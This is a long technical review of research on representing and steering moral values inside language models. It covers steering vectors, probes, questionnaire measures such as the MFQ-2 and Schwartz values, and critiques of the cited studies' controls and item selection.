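With *α* = 2, the new activation is (1 + 1.2, 2 + 1.6) = (2.2, 3.6), and its projection onto *v* is 4.2. This projection always rises by exactly *α* because *v* has length one. Projections onto directions perpendicular to *v* stay the same. For example, the projection onto (−0.8, 0.6) is 0.4 both before and after.

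| Intervention | New activation | Projection onto *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Steering towards the value, *α* = 2 | (2.2, 3.6) | 4.2 |
| Negative steering, *α* = −2 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| Ablation | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 |

These changes follow from arithmetic and would happen whatever *v* represented. The experimental result is the model's answer after the later layers process the changed activation.

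Ablation removes the component along *v*, using *h*′ = *h* − (*v · h*)*v*. Adding a direction tests whether more of it is enough to change an answer, while ablation tests whether the answer depends on it. Different interventions on the same direction can give different results. When Cho and colleagues studied how moral goodness distorts grammar ratings, removing the moral component had no reliable effect, but reversing it did. A model may hold the same information in other directions, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the value has no influence on its answers.

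### Dose-response curves and controls

Researchers usually steer at several strengths and plot the answer scores against the strength, *α*. If the direction affects the answers, positive steering should raise the score, negative steering should lower it, and stronger steering should change it more. The slope of the line summarises the effect.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured such slopes in two chat models, using 40 datasets about traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They calculated a slope for each question and found considerable variation that the averages had hidden. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering towards the trait made the model less inclined to show it on those questions. Part of this variation came from the answer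 labels. Some datasets were easier to steer when the intended answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters in the examples used to produce the vectors.

A straight dose-response line is also weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so steering by small amounts can produce a straight line even along a direction with no special role. Tan and colleagues make this point about the linear representation hypothesis, which requires the response to stay linear over a wider range.

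Steering experiments therefore need controls. Steering by the same amount in random directions shows how much the answers change from any disturbance to the model. Scores for unrelated values show whether the effect is specific, since a direction that raises loyalty as much as care isn't specific to care. A test of general ability, usually the 57-subject multiple-choice exam MMLU, shows whether steering has damaged the model.

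Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so the same *α* can be a small change in one model and a very large one in another. To compare models, researchers can divide *α* by the average length of an activation at the steered layer, which gives a relative strength *ρ*. The activation (1, 2) has length √5 ≈ 2.24. If that were also the average length, *α* = 2 would give *ρ* ≈ 0.89, far higher than in actual experiments, which often stay below 0.2.

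### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues steered seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions towards the five older moral foundations. They started from a published set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, which violates the care foundation. GPT-5-mini wrote more scenes in the same style, bringing the total to 1,325. Thirty-nine people rated how wrong the acts were on a five-point scale, giving the original scenes an average of 3.45 and the new ones 3.31.

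The care vector at each layer is the mean activation for care scenes minus the mean for scenes that involve only social norms, scaled to length one. The researchers computed the other four vectors in the same way. They checked that scenes were similar in length across categories and that the five foundations' scenes did not all score as more negative on a word-based sentiment measure. But such a measure can miss unkindness that involves no harsh words, as in a care scene where a man cancels a blind date the moment he sees the woman. Because the scenes for all five foundations depict wrongdoing and the comparison scenes don't, the five vectors may share a component for wrongdoing in general.

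To test the vectors on ordinary language, Yu and colleagues projected Reddit posts onto them. People had labelled the posts by foundation, and the researchers kept only those with a single, confident label. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations tended to score higher on that foundation's vector than non-moral posts did, so instruction tuning didn't create these distinctions.

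The separation is often small, though. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen post about a foundation such as loyalty scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post, so guessing gives 0.5. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation exceeded 0.55, but the median for each foundation ranged from only 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These figures also come from the best layer for each combination, which the researchers picked from the layers where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the sign was wrong at a third of the layers.

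Instruction tuning had opposite effects in different model families. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama vectors more consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of layers with the wrong sign fell from 33% to 4%.

The foundations did not fall into the theory's two groups. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable in all 14. Steering a model towards loyalty may therefore be much the same as steering it towards authority.

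#### What steering did to the questionnaire answers

The models then answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the MFQ-2, while the researchers added a foundation's vector at one layer. They used relative strengths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in both directions, plus no steering. They read the probability *p* that the model gave to each rating from 1 to 5 and calculated the expected rating

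*S* = 1*p*(1) + 2*p*(2) + 3*p*(3) + 4*p*(4) + 5*p*(5)

A model that splits its probability equally between ratings of 4 and 5 scores 4.5. The measure therefore detects shifts too small to change the rating the model would write.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with the dose of its vector, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. For example, adding the care vector raised the care score and subtracting it lowered the score. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

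The count is limited evidence because Yu and colleagues steered at every layer and kept the steepest of the lines that were straight enough, so a combination succeeds if even one layer out of dozens works. A random direction has about an even chance of raising the score at any given layer, and the score might also follow a nearly straight line when the pushes are small. Random directions might therefore pass the same test often, but Yu and colleagues do not report testing any.

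The size of the effect is more informative than the straightness test, which the base version of Mistral-7B passed for all five foundations even though its answers hardly moved. The reported slopes imply that the strongest push raises answers on the five-point scale by about 0.03 points in that model and 0.52 in the tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 0.08 and 0.28.

Tuning made the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral models easier to steer, but the base Qwen models had slopes two to four times as steep as the tuned ones. This broadly matches the results from the Reddit posts, where tuning sharpened the Llama and Mistral vectors and mostly blurred the Qwen ones. The agreement between two such different measurements is some evidence that the vectors capture something real about these models.

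Steering left general ability largely intact. In the eleven models that Yu and colleagues tested, accuracy on 2,000 MMLU questions fell by at most 2.25 percentage points within the main range of steering strengths. The tuned Qwen3-30B scored 26.5% before any steering, and guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall and the check is not very informative for that model.

#### Steering with sparse features

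Yu and colleagues also steered four of the models with sparse autoencoder features. For each foundation, they added the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's vector and scaled the sum to length one. The resulting vector produced a steeper slope than the original in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the new vectors had a clear effect even on loyalty and authority, where the original vectors had done little.

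In that model, the features also lowered MMLU accuracy more than the vector did, by about 3.4 points at the highest steering strength compared with 0.6 or less. This greater disruption may account for some of their larger effect. It is also unclear what the features represent. Those linked to authority included one for polite, expert-style answers and one for the job titles of assistants. One linked to fairness concerned the quality of scientific studies. Steering with a sum of features like these might change an authority score without involving the idea that people should respect legitimate leaders.

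#### From moral foundations to Schwartz's values and politics

If a vector represents a moral concern rather than a habit of answering one questionnaire, steering with it should also change answers to other questionnaires. Yu and colleagues made a vector by subtracting the average activation for authority scenes from the average for care scenes. They then steered models along it while the models filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Based on psychological research, steering towards care should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower scores for tradition and conformity. The researchers also scored the two broad groups these values belong to, self-transcendence and conservation.

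The change had the predicted sign in 76% of the 84 combinations of model and outcome. Those 84 results are far from independent, since the score for self-transcendence is an average of universalism and benevolence, and the failures cluster in a few models. Every sign was wrong in the base Mistral model. Some of the changes with the predicted sign were also tiny. The slope for benevolence in the base Qwen2.5-14B was 0.001, which counts as correct but is practically no change.

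The effect mostly didn't transfer to politics. When the 14 models were asked to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, steering towards care moved only four in the liberal direction. Three of those four were base Qwen2.5 models, which moved noticeably. Four tuned models didn't move at all, perhaps because their training discourages them from taking political positions, and the other six moved slightly in the conservative direction.

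### Other attempts to steer values

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe ConVA, a method designed to make a model express a chosen Schwartz value rather than to test whether it uses one. When they asked GPT-4o for examples of security, words such as "digital" and "financial" kept appearing, so a direction based on those examples would partly have represented computer security. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each example to express the opposite value in the same setting and sentence structure.

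A probe trained on these pairs then determines how hard to push. If *w* and *k* are the probe's weights and constant, and *P* is the probability that the activation should reach, the push is

*α* = (log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) − *w · h* − *k*) / |*w*|

Steering leaves an activation unchanged if it already reaches *P*. A separate classifier, the gate, switches steering off when a question is unrelated to values.

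Three people judged answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that 79% to 87% prioritised the intended value with this method, compared with 47% to 52% for steering with the difference of means and 30% to 43% for telling the model to play a person with that value. Without the gate, accuracy on four MMLU subjects fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing. With the gate, it was 45.5%. The gate turns the push off for unrelated questions but doesn't make it more precise. The push stays on for questions about values, so the model may reason badly there even if its sentences are fluent.

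A less carefully built vector can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) used the difference between the activations for just two sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 4, on a scale from 6 to 36.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
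|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty (*α* = 5) | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal (*α* = −5) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Average of 1,282 Norwegians | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by more than 8, and steering towards betrayal raised loyalty slightly too. Both brought the five scores closer together, so the model was mostly losing the distinctions between foundations. In two Qwen models, the same vector left the five scores within 0.13 points of one another. Andersen and Dichas tried only one layer, at a strength they had chosen on a different model, so their result is evidence against this crude kind of vector but not against steering in general. Prompting the models to answer as a particular sort of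 person shifted the foundations strongly in the expected directions.

An earlier experiment changed the reasons a model gave for its answers. In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) moved the small model Gemma-2B's activations towards those for the statement that only moral duties matter and away from those for the statement that only consequences matter, or the reverse. Two other language models classified the answers as appealing more to duty or to consequences, as intended. In the published example, about whether to report a criminal parent, the model recommended reporting every time and changed only its justification.

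### The argument from steering to use

Researchers often conclude from results like these that a model uses its moral concepts. For care, the full argument would be:

1. The direction *v* represents care in the model.
2. Adding *v* makes the model's answers express more care, and subtracting it makes them express less.
3. Equal pushes along random directions, or along directions for other values, don't have this effect, and adding *v* doesn't change unrelated answers in the same way.
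4. If all this is true, the steered model's answers depend on its representation of care.
5. They depend on it in the same way when nobody is steering.

It follows that the model uses its representation of care when it answers moral questions.

Successful steering can't show that *v* represents care, because in one of the models Abootorabi and colleagues steered, directions without a human-like arrangement worked almost as well as directions with one. Independent evidence that it does has to come from tests such as the one with Reddit posts, where the separation was real but modest. The evidence that answers shift with steering is good for some models and weak for others. The biggest gap is in the evidence for specificity, because Yu and colleagues report how each foundation's vector changes the score for that foundation but not for the other four.

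These gaps leave room for explanations on which steering works but the model doesn't normally use the concept.

#### The push makes value words likelier

A model's last step turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token, so adding a direction to that activation can directly raise the scores of certain words. Jin and colleagues looked at which tokens their vectors favour near the end of Llama-3-8B. The benevolence vector favoured "volunteer", the achievement vector "perseverance" and the hedonism vector "indulge". They don't steer the last five layers, but a change made at an earlier layer stays in the residual stream and can reach the final activation.

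A steered model might therefore mention volunteering more often without weighing anyone's welfare differently, and a judge asked whether the answer prioritises benevolence might well say yes. The unchanged verdict on the criminal parent shows that steering can change a model's moral vocabulary without changing its moral decisions.

Numerical ratings rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because making "compassion" more likely doesn't by itself make "5" more likely. But steering could still work like a hint, as if someone had written "compassion" next to the question, and the model could then give higher ratings to whatever usually appears near that word. Researchers could test this with a second vector, made from texts that contain the word but have nothing to do with the value, such as a street address on Compassion Road. If this second vector raised the care score just as much,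 the concept of care would not be needed to explain the effect.

#### The push makes the model agree with everything

On the MFQ-2, a higher number means stronger endorsement, so a vector that made the model more agreeable would raise the care score. It would also produce a dose-response curve and leave the model's knowledge of physics intact. But it would raise the scores for the other foundations too, which would distinguish it from a vector specific to care.

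The test with Schwartz's questionnaire is the best evidence against this explanation, because its correction for the average answer cancels out any general rise in agreement. Pushing towards care raised some values and lowered others in most models, which a general rise in agreement can't explain. But that experiment used the difference between care and authority, not the vectors that produced the 68 straight lines, so agreement may still partly explain those lines.

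Gemma's behaviour on the Norwegian questionnaire has a different cause. Steering it towards loyalty largely removed the differences between its scores on the five foundations. Their average rose only from 28.1 to 29.0, so Gemma wasn't agreeing more overall.

#### The push creates states the model never enters by itself

A large enough change may produce an activation that no ordinary text would, and the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Andersen and Dichas saw an extreme case in a Norwegian model, which gave the same rating to every item once *α* reached 20.

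A push with a relative strength of 0.2 is 0.2 times the length of the whole activation, so it can be large compared with the activation's usual component along one direction. If the activation's length were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would typically be 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the total, and the push would be almost 13 times that. Real activations are spread unevenly, and the component along a value direction may vary more than most, so the true ratio could be much lower. The relevant comparison is with how far ordinary texts move the model along *v*.

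The MMLU results make severe damage unlikely in most of the models, but a model could still answer astronomy questions correctly with its care component far outside the normal range. Steering also seems most dependable when the model already shows the behaviour without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that vectors generalise best in such cases.

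A better test would borrow the size of the push from a real text. If *g* is the activation for a story about cruelty, researchers can replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + (*v · g* − *v · h*)*v*

so that the new activation has exactly the care component that the story produced. If *h* has a projection of 2.2 and *g* has one of 3.0, the push is 0.8. The combination is still artificial, but its care component is one that the model reaches by itself. If such small changes altered the answers about care, and equally small changes along other directions didn't, the step from steered to normal behaviour would be much safer.

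### What questionnaire answers can show

A questionnaire has several advantages as a measure of steering. The answers are numbers, so nobody has to judge whether a paragraph sounds caring. The items cover several values, so readers can see unwanted effects on other values if researchers report them. The items also come from psychologists rather than from the scenes used to produce the vectors.

Researchers can't assume that a model is responding to the questions at all. Andersen and Dichas checked this with two control items that any attentive person would answer in an obvious way. Three of their six models failed before any steering. Those models' average scores still looked quite human, because answers near the middle of the scale resemble a moderate Norwegian's. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed with a probability of 99% when 1 meant the lowest rating, but only 30% when the researchers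 reversed the scale. It was apparently responding to the position of the digits and not to their meaning. Steering experiments could also reverse the scale, since a push towards care should raise the digit on the normal scale and lower it on the reversed one.

Even with all these safeguards, a questionnaire measures how a model rates values, not whether it understands them. A model steered towards fairness might give fairness the top rating and still answer that the teacher who favoured the board member's child did nothing wrong. Steering that works on general statements can also fail on other material, such as abstract definitions.

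To find out whether a fairness direction contributes to verdicts, researchers would have to steer the model while it judges cases. Removing the direction (ablation) is more informative than adding it, because adding it inserts the same amount of unfairness into every story, including one where the child deserved the higher mark. If the direction does contribute, ablation should weaken the model's condemnation of the biased marks but make little difference when the teacher marks fairly and shouts at the class.

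## From abstract principle to concrete case and decision

A model might explain fairness correctly and still fail to recognise that the teacher's biased marks are unfair. Connecting a value with a case takes two abilities, grounding and application. Grounding means recognising a value in an event that doesn't name it, such as curiosity in the story of the children and the diary. Application means using a value to make a choice. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model chooses between searching for hidden treasure and returning home safely, and a model primed with curiosity should be more likely to choose the treasure.

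A model can identify the value involved in a story without being able to choose the option that fits it, and the reverse is also possible. It may identify curiosity as the value but still choose at random between hunting for treasure and going home. If the prompt labels the treasure hunt as the curious option, the model can pick it without having identified that the story involves curiosity.

### Why a correct definition proves little

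Dictionaries, textbooks and sermons repeatedly define loyalty in much the same words, so a model can learn to produce a good definition from them alone. Descriptions of loyal acts have no standard wording, since one may be about a person keeping a friend's secret and another about a person staying with a team that keeps losing.

A person's ability to define a concept correctly is decent evidence that they understand it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haikus wrongly and also write them with the wrong number of syllables, so either task exposes the mistake. A model may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, and then a correct definition no longer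 implies correct use.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when they had to write or edit an example of a concept they could define, they failed about 40% of the time. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were shown, where guessing would misclassify half. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. These results show that a model can define a concept without being able to use it. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts was moral, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate how often a current model misapplies a value such as loyalty.

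Choices pose a further problem because an option has many features besides the value it expresses. The LessWrong discussion *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors* describes an experiment in which Ashkinaze and colleagues showed models a user's choices, with kindness always expressed in formal language and fairness in casual language. When the researchers swapped the styles, nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases on average, and otherwise followed the style. This wasn't exactly a mistake, since the user's earlier choices were equally consistent with a preference for formal language. But the models chose correctly when the prompt stated which value each option embodied, so they could apply a value once it had been identified for them.

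### Training probes on abstract descriptions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's abstract representation of a value carries over to events and choices. They studied ten values (patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest) in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 sentences, half related to the value and half unrelated. The related sentences had to contain the value word. A model then expanded each sentence into an interpretation of at most 80 words, and these interpretations served as the abstract descriptions. GPT-4o scored every word in them from 0 (irrelevant to the value) to 6 (highly relevant). The researchers trained each probe on 720 descriptions and kept 80 for testing.

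According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o wrote the interpretations, but according to the appendix, each tested model wrote its own. If GPT-4o wrote them, all six models processed the same texts and their results are easy to compare, but the models never had to explain a value themselves. If each model wrote its own, the probes learned from six different sets of texts, and each probe may have adapted to the phrases its model uses most often.

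The probe predicts a word's score from the activation *x* as

*P*(*x*) = max(0, *w · x* + *b*)

so it never predicts a negative score. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = average of (*y* − *P*(*x*))² + *λ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + |*w*₃| + …)

Here *y* is GPT-4o's score and *λ* is 0.0001. If the probe predicts 3 for a word that GPT-4o scored 4, the squared error is 1. If GPT-4o scored the word 0, the squared error is 9. The other term penalises large weights and pushes many of them towards zero, so the probe relies on fewer of the activation's numbers.

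Zhang and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores. They applied these probes, without further training, to stories and to a third set of texts meant to represent reasoning about decisions. For each text they averaged the probe's scores over all tokens. On curiosity texts, a curiosity probe should score higher than it does on courage texts and higher than the courage probe does.

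| Model | Layers | Layer probed | Lead on descriptions | Lead on stories | Lead on decision reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Llama3-3B | 28 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 14 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 18 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The lead is the matched score minus the highest mismatched score, divided by the matched score and averaged over the ten values. A lead of 0.23 means that the highest mismatched score was, on average, 77% of the matched score. All the leads are positive, and they are about as large on stories as on descriptions. The best layer was near the middle in most models, but in Gemma2-9B it was the eighth of 42, early enough that this probe may respond mainly to the meanings of single words.

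### Do the probes recognise values in stories?

In the published scores for Qwen3-8B, matched pairs averaged 0.31 on descriptions and 0.20 on stories, while mismatched pairs averaged 0.14 and 0.10. In both tests, each of the ten matched pairs scored higher than every mismatched pair with the same probe or the same texts. Some margins were small, though, such as on descriptions, where equality paired with itself scored 0.34 and one pairing of equality with cooperation scored 0.32.

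The stories came from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Quora and CNN news articles. The researchers asked GPT-4o for stories whose link to the value was debatable, which makes the task harder and the result more impressive. A probe that had learned only the word "curiosity" would be of little use on the diary story.

The probe might still have learned a family of words. The related training sentences all contained the value word, so their interpretations probably repeated it and its near-synonyms, and a story about curiosity is likely to use words from the same family, such as "discovered" or "wondered". Some stories in the appendix even name the value only to say that it is absent. One describes a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by her ego, and another describes a struggling power grid as "not a system at rest". To rule out this explanation, researchers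 would have to remove such stories and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only which words occur.

The results are also averages over sets of texts, so they don't measure how often a model grounds a value correctly. A probe could have a clear lead on average and still assign many individual stories to the wrong value.

As an outside check on the probes, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the stories for all ten values, and the ratings agreed well with the probes. But these models were trained on much the same kind of text as GPT-4o, which produced the scores used to train the probes. If language models tend to rate any story about soldiers as patriotic, the probe and all three models will make the same mistake.

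Human labels would make a better answer key. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) provides 1,000 short Russian texts about everyday situations, each labelled by two people working independently. A model has to name the main Schwartz value in a text, followed by two alternatives. The ranked answers help researchers distinguish a near miss, such as conformity in place of tradition, from a larger error, such as stimulation in place of tradition. The set tests a model's answers, but researchers could run a probe on the same texts.

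The third set of texts fits its label less well. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a story, asked it to analyse the content "only from the perspective of human-value", and probed the response. The task required no decision, so the probe was applied to commentary on values, which resembles the training descriptions more than it resembles a decision. Consistent with this, matched pairs in Qwen3-8B averaged 0.29 on the commentaries, almost as high as on the descriptions and well above the stories. Evidence that the models apply values to decisions therefore has to come from steering.

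### Stable anchors or easy questions?

In the steering tests, Zhang and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction while it read a text, then asked it whether the text was related to the value and recorded the probability of "yes". To test decisions, they presented a situation with two options and asked "What would you do?" Pushing towards a value made the models more likely to answer "yes" for stories and to choose the option that expressed the value, and pushing away had the opposite effect. For abstract descriptions, the average probability of "yes" stayed at about 50% at every steering strength.

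Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values are "stable representational anchors", which steering cannot easily move, while judgements about particular events remain flexible. They also raise the possibility that descriptions lie in "safe regions" where steering has hardly any visible effect.

Item selection offers a simpler explanation. The researchers removed stories and decisions on which the unsteered model was already nearly certain, so the average started at about 50% with most answers in the middle. They did not filter the descriptions this way, and the average there was also about 50%, but only because the model was almost sure that half the texts were related to the value and that the rest were not.

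Probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to move. A model computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. For a choice between "yes" and "no", the difference between the two scores is the logit:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0. If steering adds 1 to the logit, the probability rises to 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. A probability of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6, and adding 1 raises the probability to only about 0.996.

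| Unsteered answers | Average before | After adding 1 | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |
| All at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Half at 0.99, half at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Half at 0.999, half at 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.51 |

A push that lifts undecided stories by 23 percentage points would therefore lift a set of descriptions like the one in the fourth row by about one point, which would look like no effect on a graph. The published pattern could appear even if abstract and concrete representations responded identically. Zhang and colleagues notice how one-sided the answers to descriptions are and treat this as a discovery about abstract concepts, but it may only mean that the question was easy, since a text that explains courage, probably using the word, is obviously related to courage.

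The idea of stable anchors could still be right. A push of 3 should have raised the average in the fourth row to 0.58, so if the stories shifted that much and the descriptions were no more one-sided than that row, a flat line would be informative. A fair comparison would either use stories and descriptions with the same starting probabilities or plot the change in the logit. Asking whether a description of perseverance is related to courage, for example, could help match the starting probabilities. The comparison would also need equal pushes. The researchers scaled the steering strength separately for each model and value, used different scales for stories and decisions, and list no scales for descriptions.

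### What the shifts in judgement and choice show

Even where steering changed the answers, it is not obvious that the model saw more of the value in the text. The model was asked whether a text is "related" to a value, which is a vague word. In one published example, a critic praises a mediocre novel to secure early access to future releases. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was not related to integrity. When steered towards integrity, it answered that the story was related, because the critic had compromised their integrity. Both answers are sensible. When steered towards courage, the same model judged the story of the egotistical scientist to be related to courage because the text mentions that courage was not her motive. Steering seems to have changed how broadly the model applied the word "related", rather than what it found in the story.

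A more important limitation is that Zhang and colleagues report no controls that steer along random directions or the directions of other values. Any steering that made the model more likely to answer "yes" would produce the same rising curves for stories. The test on descriptions could not reveal such a bias, because those answers hardly change anyway.

A few examples from another part of the experiment seem better explained by a general tendency to say yes than by the values being steered. In one, Mistral-7B had to judge whether a speaker's refusal to give technical details about drugs and dopamine was reasonable. Steering towards curiosity changed its answer from "unknown" to "yes", although greater sympathy for curiosity should, if anything, make the refusal seem less reasonable. Steering towards patriotism likewise made it approve of a refusal to celebrate the American invasion of Iraq.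 These are selected examples, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

The decision test has a similar weakness. The instructions for writing the dilemmas list the option that expresses the value as option A, so steering the model towards the letter A would look like steering it towards the value. Tan and colleagues had found that steering can depend on the answer letter. Swapping the options in half the dilemmas would have ruled out an effect of the letter.

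In one published case, the letter a model answers with doesn't match the text that follows it. Llama3-8B is asked whether to accept a free dessert (A) or decline it because it is already full (B). Without steering, the model answers A but gives the text of option B. When steered away from satiety, it answers B but recommends accepting the dessert. Scoring only the letters would therefore record a change from accepting to declining, when the text changed from declining to accepting.

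Other examples are more convincing. In one, a friend has spent months planning a hiking trip with the character the model plays, and the character's boss offers tickets to a rare concert on the same day. Llama3-8B keeps the promise to the friend when it is unsteered or steered away from individualism, and chooses the concert when steered towards it. The option letter it gives matches the choice it states, and the change is what individualism would predict. This would be good evidence that the steering direction influences decisions if steering equally strongly in a random direction left the answer unchanged, and if the effect remained when the two options were swapped.

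Such a steering result would not yet show that the model fully applies the value, because the value comes from outside, as if someone had told the model to be more individualistic. To apply values by itself, a model has to recognise that keeping the promise conflicts with going to the concert, and then choose between them. Ablation could test for this. If a commitment to integrity normally makes the model keep the promise, removing the integrity direction should make the model more likely to break it.

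### Recognising values in another copy's writing

Researchers can also test grounding without looking inside a model, by having it infer which value a text expresses. In 2026, *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* did this with two copies of the same model. One copy, the Generator, received a target value and a type of relationship and wrote a text expressing the value in that setting. The other, the Inquisitor, tried to infer the value from the text.

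The four types of relationship come from a theory of social life. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as shared, as a family does with food. In equality matching, they keep things even, for instance by taking turns. Authority ranking covers relations between superiors and subordinates, and market pricing covers exchanges in proportion to what each side pays. The same value can look different in each type. For example, ambition might mean undercutting a rival in a market, or wanting to be the favourite child in a family.

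Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models all recognised the values well overall. They had most trouble with the self-enhancement values (achievement and power), particularly in communal settings.

This weakness may arise because the Inquisitor fails to recognise ambition within a family, or because the Generator fails to express it. Chat models learn to write agreeably, so a model asked to depict a power-hungry sister might produce a helpful one who likes to organise things, and a reader would be right to see benevolence in that text. Showing the same texts to people would separate the two explanations. If people could identify the value and the Inquisitor couldn't, the Inquisitor would be failing to recognise it.

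Human readers would also help to interpret the successes. Two copies of a model have the same habits of expression, so they could achieve high accuracy with a narrow set of stock associations. If a model always conveys tradition through a grandmother's recipe, its copy will probably make the connection, but this wouldn't show that it could recognise tradition in a village's refusal to move its market day. A stricter test would have each model read texts by other models and by people.

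The paper concludes that value representations emerge in particular social contexts rather than being abstract attributes of a model. Uneven accuracy across settings is weak support for this. A model could use one representation of power in all settings and still detect power less accurately in families, just as people do when a domineering relative also takes care of them. Deciding between these possibilities would require examining the model's activations. If a probe for power trained on market scenes worked equally well on family scenes, the representation would not depend much on the setting.

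### Do general endorsements predict judgements about cases?

Someone who rates loyalty as very important should also judge a betrayal harshly. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for this kind of consistency. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and then judged short scenes, each showing a violation of one moral foundation. The study was also meant to include Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but they didn't give valid answers.

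The study measured the connection by *R*², the share of the variation in judgements of the scenes that the questionnaire scores account for. *R*² was mostly below 0.08 for the models and never much above 0.10, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 for people. The paper describes the models' mismatch as moral hypocrisy, though people's principles evidently don't fully predict their judgements either.

However, *R*² can detect a connection only if the answers vary. Claude 2.1 gave the same rating to all 30 questionnaire items when they came in one particular order, and a score that never changes can't predict anything. Even a model with consistent principles could pose this problem. Suppose it rates loyalty 5 every time and condemns every betrayal just as firmly. There is then no variation for the questionnaire to explain, and if the answers vary slightly at random, *R*² will be close to zero. Among people,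 much of the variation reflects real differences, because some care far more about loyalty than others. Repeated answers from one model may differ mostly by chance. The low figures could therefore come from a model whose judgements don't follow its stated principles, or from one with steady principles and slightly noisy answers.

Comparing a model's general ranking of values with the ranking implied by its choices avoids this problem. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire with choices in a large collection of action scenarios, for ten models and 47 people. The models made very similar choices regardless of their country of origin, while the people's choices varied widely. On average, models and people ranked the values in much the same order. The paper still concludes that understanding values does not straightforwardly lead to acting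 consistently with them. Both findings can hold, because a group can on average rank fairness above achievement in both tests even if many of its members, or many of a model's individual answers, reverse the order from one test to the other.

Later studies have improved the comparison in other ways. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It collected 40 questionnaire answers and 1,440 responses to value conflicts from each model, and corrected both sets of scores for that model's own average. A language model scored the responses, and its scores agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

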